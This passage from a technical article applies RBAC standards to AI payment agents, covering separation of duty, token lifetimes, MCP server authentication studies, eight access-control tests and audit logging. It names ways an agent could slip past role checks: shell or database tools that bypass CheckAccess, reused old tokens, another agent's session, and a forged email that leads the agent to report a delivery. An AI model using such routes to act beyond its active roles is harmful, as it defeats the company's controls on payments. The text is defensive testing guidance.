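Waiting needs a change to the DSD rule. If $\mathit{token\_roles}(s)$ is the set of roles for which the session still has working tokens, the rule becomes

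$$\forall (rs,n) \in DSD,\ \forall s \in SESSIONS:\ \big|\big(\mathit{session\_roles}(s) \cup \mathit{token\_roles}(s)\big) \cap rs\big| < n$$

In the example, the system would refuse to activate Payer until minute 60. With five-minute tokens, the wait would be at most five minutes, which an agent that pays in batches could easily tolerate. The standard doesn't require this wait, but it's a practical choice when an outside service can't revoke tokens or call CheckAccess. For payments, a fresh check is worth the extra request.

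The program should renew very short-lived tokens automatically while the role is active, and ask a person to approve only consequential actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that frequent approval requests wear people down until they grant broad, lasting approvals.

### Roles assigned centrally, sessions opened locally

Agents usually work with several services, each of which may have its own sessions. The dispute over whether sessions belong in core RBAC centred on this arrangement.

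Li, Byun and Bertino wanted to make sessions optional because of enterprise security management systems such as SAM Jupiter and IBM Tivoli. An administrator assigns roles in a central system, which then creates accounts, changes group memberships and edits access lists in the company's databases, applications and operating systems. Users log in to those target systems directly, so the central system has no sessions of its own. The standard requires sessions, so it excludes such products, even though Li, Byun and Bertino considered them among the most important uses of RBAC.

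In *RBAC Standard Rationale*, Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu replied that a central system can rely on its target systems' sessions, as NIST's Role Control Center does. The Role Control Center represents each role as a group in the target system. When a user logs in there, the target system opens a local session with the groups the Role Control Center has granted, which count as the session's active roles.

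This answers the objection about conformance but doesn't solve the problem of enforcing DSD. The reply doesn't list DSD among the requirements that the Role Control Center meets. The design makes DSD difficult because enforcing it depends on which roles are active, and only the target systems have that information. SSD needs only the role assignments, which the central system has. The description also includes no obvious way for users to activate only some of their groups at login.

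Suppose the payables agent has a session in the order system with Approver active and another in the payment system with Payer active. Each service counts one role from the conflicting set, and the central system has no sessions to count. Every record is accurate and no check detects a conflict, but the agent can approve and pay at the same time.

INCITS 459, the companion standard on implementing RBAC and exchanging data between RBAC systems, was not meant to solve this. *Implementation and Interoperability of Role Based Access Control*, a presentation on the draft by Coyne, the chair of its task group, describes the standard's approach to interoperability as "static rather than dynamic". One system can send another its roles, assignments and constraints, including dynamic constraints on a user. None of the exchange functions in the presentation sends a session's active roles. Two services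 could therefore share the same DSD rule without either having a record of which roles the agent has active in the other.

Central assignment can weaken SSD too. In one use case from the presentation, the central system may send changes to its target systems in batches. Suppose an administrator replaces the agent's Payer role with Approver. The central SSD check passes, but if the order system receives the change an hour before the payment system does, the agent can do both jobs during that hour. The central system could prevent this by sending removals first and waiting for each target system to confirm them before sending new assignments.

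DSD can cover both services only if they share a record of active roles and each checks it before activating another role. If an outside bank or supplier won't use that record, an SSD rule is the safer choice for roles that conflict across services.

### How often agent tool servers check identity

A server can't check the right session unless it can identify the caller, and many public MCP servers don't require callers to identify themselves. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, which Wei and Xiong cite in their work on access control. (A different team wrote the survey above.) They collected 28,715 possible servers from two security search engines, sent each an MCP handshake and found 7,973 live servers. A manual review of 100 of these found one false positive.

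| How the server authenticates callers | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The servers without authentication can't tie a call to a user's session, so at most 59.45% of the servers could meet the correct-session condition. The real share is probably lower. A static key shows that the caller has the key but normally doesn't show which role is active, so an agent that drops the Payer role and keeps the key can still pay.

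OAuth did not guarantee safety either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. 96.6% of the servers had flaws in the automatic registration of new client programs. For example, some let an anonymous attacker register a client that would receive a victim's authorisation code.

These figures don't describe MCP servers in general. Most of the unauthenticated servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations, although one exposed more than 5,000 customer records from an internal system. The 119 OAuth servers were also a selective sample, because all of them supported automatic registration and the researchers had to leave out 316 servers with strict enterprise access controls, which may well have been better protected.

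A later study, *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), tested 414 public MCP servers in July and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth, though some of these may have used static tokens or keys for authentication instead. The comparable figure from the earlier study is 69.55%, but the two studies found their servers in different ways, so the difference isn't evidence that security got worse. Padilla also found 687 tools that could run shell commands without access controls, which would give an agent a way around checks on its other tools.

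The two studies show that a company shouldn't assume a tool server checks identity just because it supports MCP. Neither looked at private servers inside companies, where most payment tools presumably run, or tested whether servers check roles.

### Eight tests for the payables agent

The tests below need two agent identities, A and B, that each hold Approver and Payer. The company has the DSD rule ({Approver, Payer}, 2) and no SSD rule that forbids these assignments. The tester also needs an order ready for approval, an invoice ready for payment and a payment service connected to a test account.

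A script should replace the language model and write the tool calls, with the rest of the agent's program unchanged. A model might refuse to make a suspicious payment, and the tester could mistake the refusal for a working access check. Each test starts with new sessions, no active roles and no working tokens from earlier tests.

| Test | Set-up | Expected result | Log entry that reveals a failure |
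|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Normal payment | A activates Payer and pays the invoice | The payment succeeds | A refusal while Payer is active |
| 2. Conflicting roles | A activates Approver, then requests Payer | The system refuses Payer, and Approver stays active | One session with both roles active |
| 3. Inactive role | A has only Approver active and tries to pay | The service refuses | A payment by A while Payer is inactive |
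| 4. Another route | As in test 3, but A tries every other tool that might cause a payment, such as a shell or database tool | No payment or payment record changes | A payment or changed record with no matching CheckAccess entry |
| 5. Another agent's session | A has Approver active and B has Payer active. A requests a payment using B's session ID | The service refuses | A payment in B's session from a caller that authenticated as A |
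| 6. Excessive token | A has only Approver active and requests a token for approving and paying | The system refuses, or issues a token for approving only | A new token with the payment permission while only Approver is active |
| 7. Old token | A obtains a token as Approver, drops the role, activates Payer and uses the old token to approve the order | The service refuses | An approval with the old token after the entry for DropActiveRole |
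| 8. Two services | A activates Approver in the order system, then requests Payer in the payment system | The payment system refuses Payer | Overlapping sessions for A, one with each role |

Test 1 comes first because a broken system that refuses everything would pass most of the later tests. It confirms that the agent can make a legitimate payment. If test 2 fails, the DSD rule isn't working, and the tester should fix that before going on. Tests 3 and 4 look for actions that bypass the check, test 5 for checks on the wrong session, and tests 6 and 7 for credentials that don't match the active roles.

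A refusal counts as a pass only if it happens for the right reason. If the payment service rejects test 3 because the invoice has the wrong date, the test shows nothing about roles. The tester should read the reason for each refusal and confirm that the same payment succeeds with Payer active.

Test 7 can also measure the overlap if the tester repeats the approval every minute, with a new test order each time, until the service refuses. With the 60-minute token from the earlier example, approvals would continue until about minute 60. If the company relies on waiting for the old token to expire, the system should refuse to activate Payer while that token still works.

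The tester can use the same method for other ways of losing a role. In one test, an administrator removes Approver from A during the session, and A then tries the old token. In another, A schedules a payment and drops Payer before the payment date. The company should decide in advance whether that payment should go ahead, because a payment that was legitimate when the agent scheduled it may not need cancelling.

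A product can conform to the standard and still fail test 8, in which case the company needs an SSD rule or a shared record of active roles. The tester should also repeat test 8 with a parent session and a child session in place of the two services.

Passing all eight tests doesn't prove that no other route exists, particularly if the agent can run arbitrary commands. The company should repeat test 4 whenever it gives the agent a new tool, and tests 6 and 7 whenever it changes how it issues tokens.

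### What the log has to record

The tests depend on a log, which INCITS 359 doesn't require. But according to the scope statement of INCITS 459, *Requirements for the Implementation and Interoperability of Role Based Access Control* (ANSI, 2011), a compliant product "shall include an audit and reporting function". A buyer who wants these records should ask about both standards.

The scope statement doesn't list what the log must contain, and a record of role assignments alone wouldn't be enough for the eight tests. For an agent, each entry should have:

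- the time
- the agent, and the person it acts for
- the session and its active roles
- the operation and the object
- the decision and the reason for it
- an identifier for the token, but not the token itself

The log also needs an entry each time the agent activates or drops a role and each time the system issues or revokes a token. It should include refusals, because a refusal is the expected result of most of the tests. The payment and order services need their own logs. If an action bypasses CheckAccess, the access control system has no entry for it, and the tester can find it only by comparing the two sets of records.

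The company can automate this comparison. For each successful action in a service's log, a program finds the roles that were active in the agent's session at that time and applies the CheckAccess formula. If none of those roles has the required permission, the program reports the action. In the token example, it would report an approval at minute 20, because only Payer was active then.

The standard's SessionRoles and SessionPermissions functions return only a session's current roles and permissions, so the program still needs the history of activations and drops. It also needs the permissions each role had at the time, in case an administrator has changed them since. The services' clocks should agree closely, since a difference of a few seconds could make a legitimate approval appear to come after the agent dropped the role.

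This comparison would catch problems that the eight tests missed, but only after the agent had acted. By then, a payment may be impossible to reverse.

### Roles as an outer limit or a decision for each action

Surveys from 2026 differ on how much an agent's access should depend on its role. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, keeps roles for "broad entitlements" and adds a separate access decision for each tool call. It objects to approving a tool in advance because nobody yet knows what sequence of calls the agent will make. The same objection applies to role activation, which happens before the agent has chosen most of its actions.

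Wei and Xiong move further away from roles. They argue that RBAC assumes code running under a role behaves as the role's designer expects, whereas an agent decides its own actions while running. They would define the agent's authority by the effects a task may have, such as which data it may disclose and how much money it may spend. Zhou and Zhang call for a separate decision at each trust boundary, the point where work or data passes to another system or party. In their example, permission to read a document doesn't include permission to send it to an outside service.

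Deciding whether to allow each action has a clear advantage for separation of duty because, unlike a DSD rule, the decision can depend on which order is involved. For example, the payment service could refuse an agent's request to pay for an order that the agent itself approved.

But decisions about individual actions need reliable facts. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a system without them may refuse too many actions or rely on information from the model it is supposed to control. For example, if a rule allows payment once the goods have arrived, and a forged email leads the agent to report a delivery, the system would approve the payment. A role check is cruder, but it doesn't depend on the model's account of events.

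The safer design is to require both:

$$\mathit{allow}(s, op, ob) = \mathit{CheckAccess}(s, op, ob) \wedge \mathit{action\_rule}(s, op, ob)$$

Because the role check and the action rule must both allow an action, a mistake in the action rule can't give the agent a permission that its active roles lack. If the forged email arrives while only Approver is active, CheckAccess still refuses the payment. If the company replaced the role check with the action rule, the same mistake would release the money. The surveys support their designs mainly with argument rather than measurements from companies using them, but this advantage follows logically from requiring both checks.

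The final check on a payment should be in the payment service, where it is harder to bypass than a check close to the model. A check there has less information about the task and may receive only a token, so the agent's program should also send the session and order number. The service should take the approver's identity from the order system's own records, not from anything the model has written.

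A company that adds this rule should test it by having Agent A approve an order, drop Approver, let its token expire, activate Payer and try to pay for the same order. CheckAccess should return true, but the payment service should still refuse the payment.
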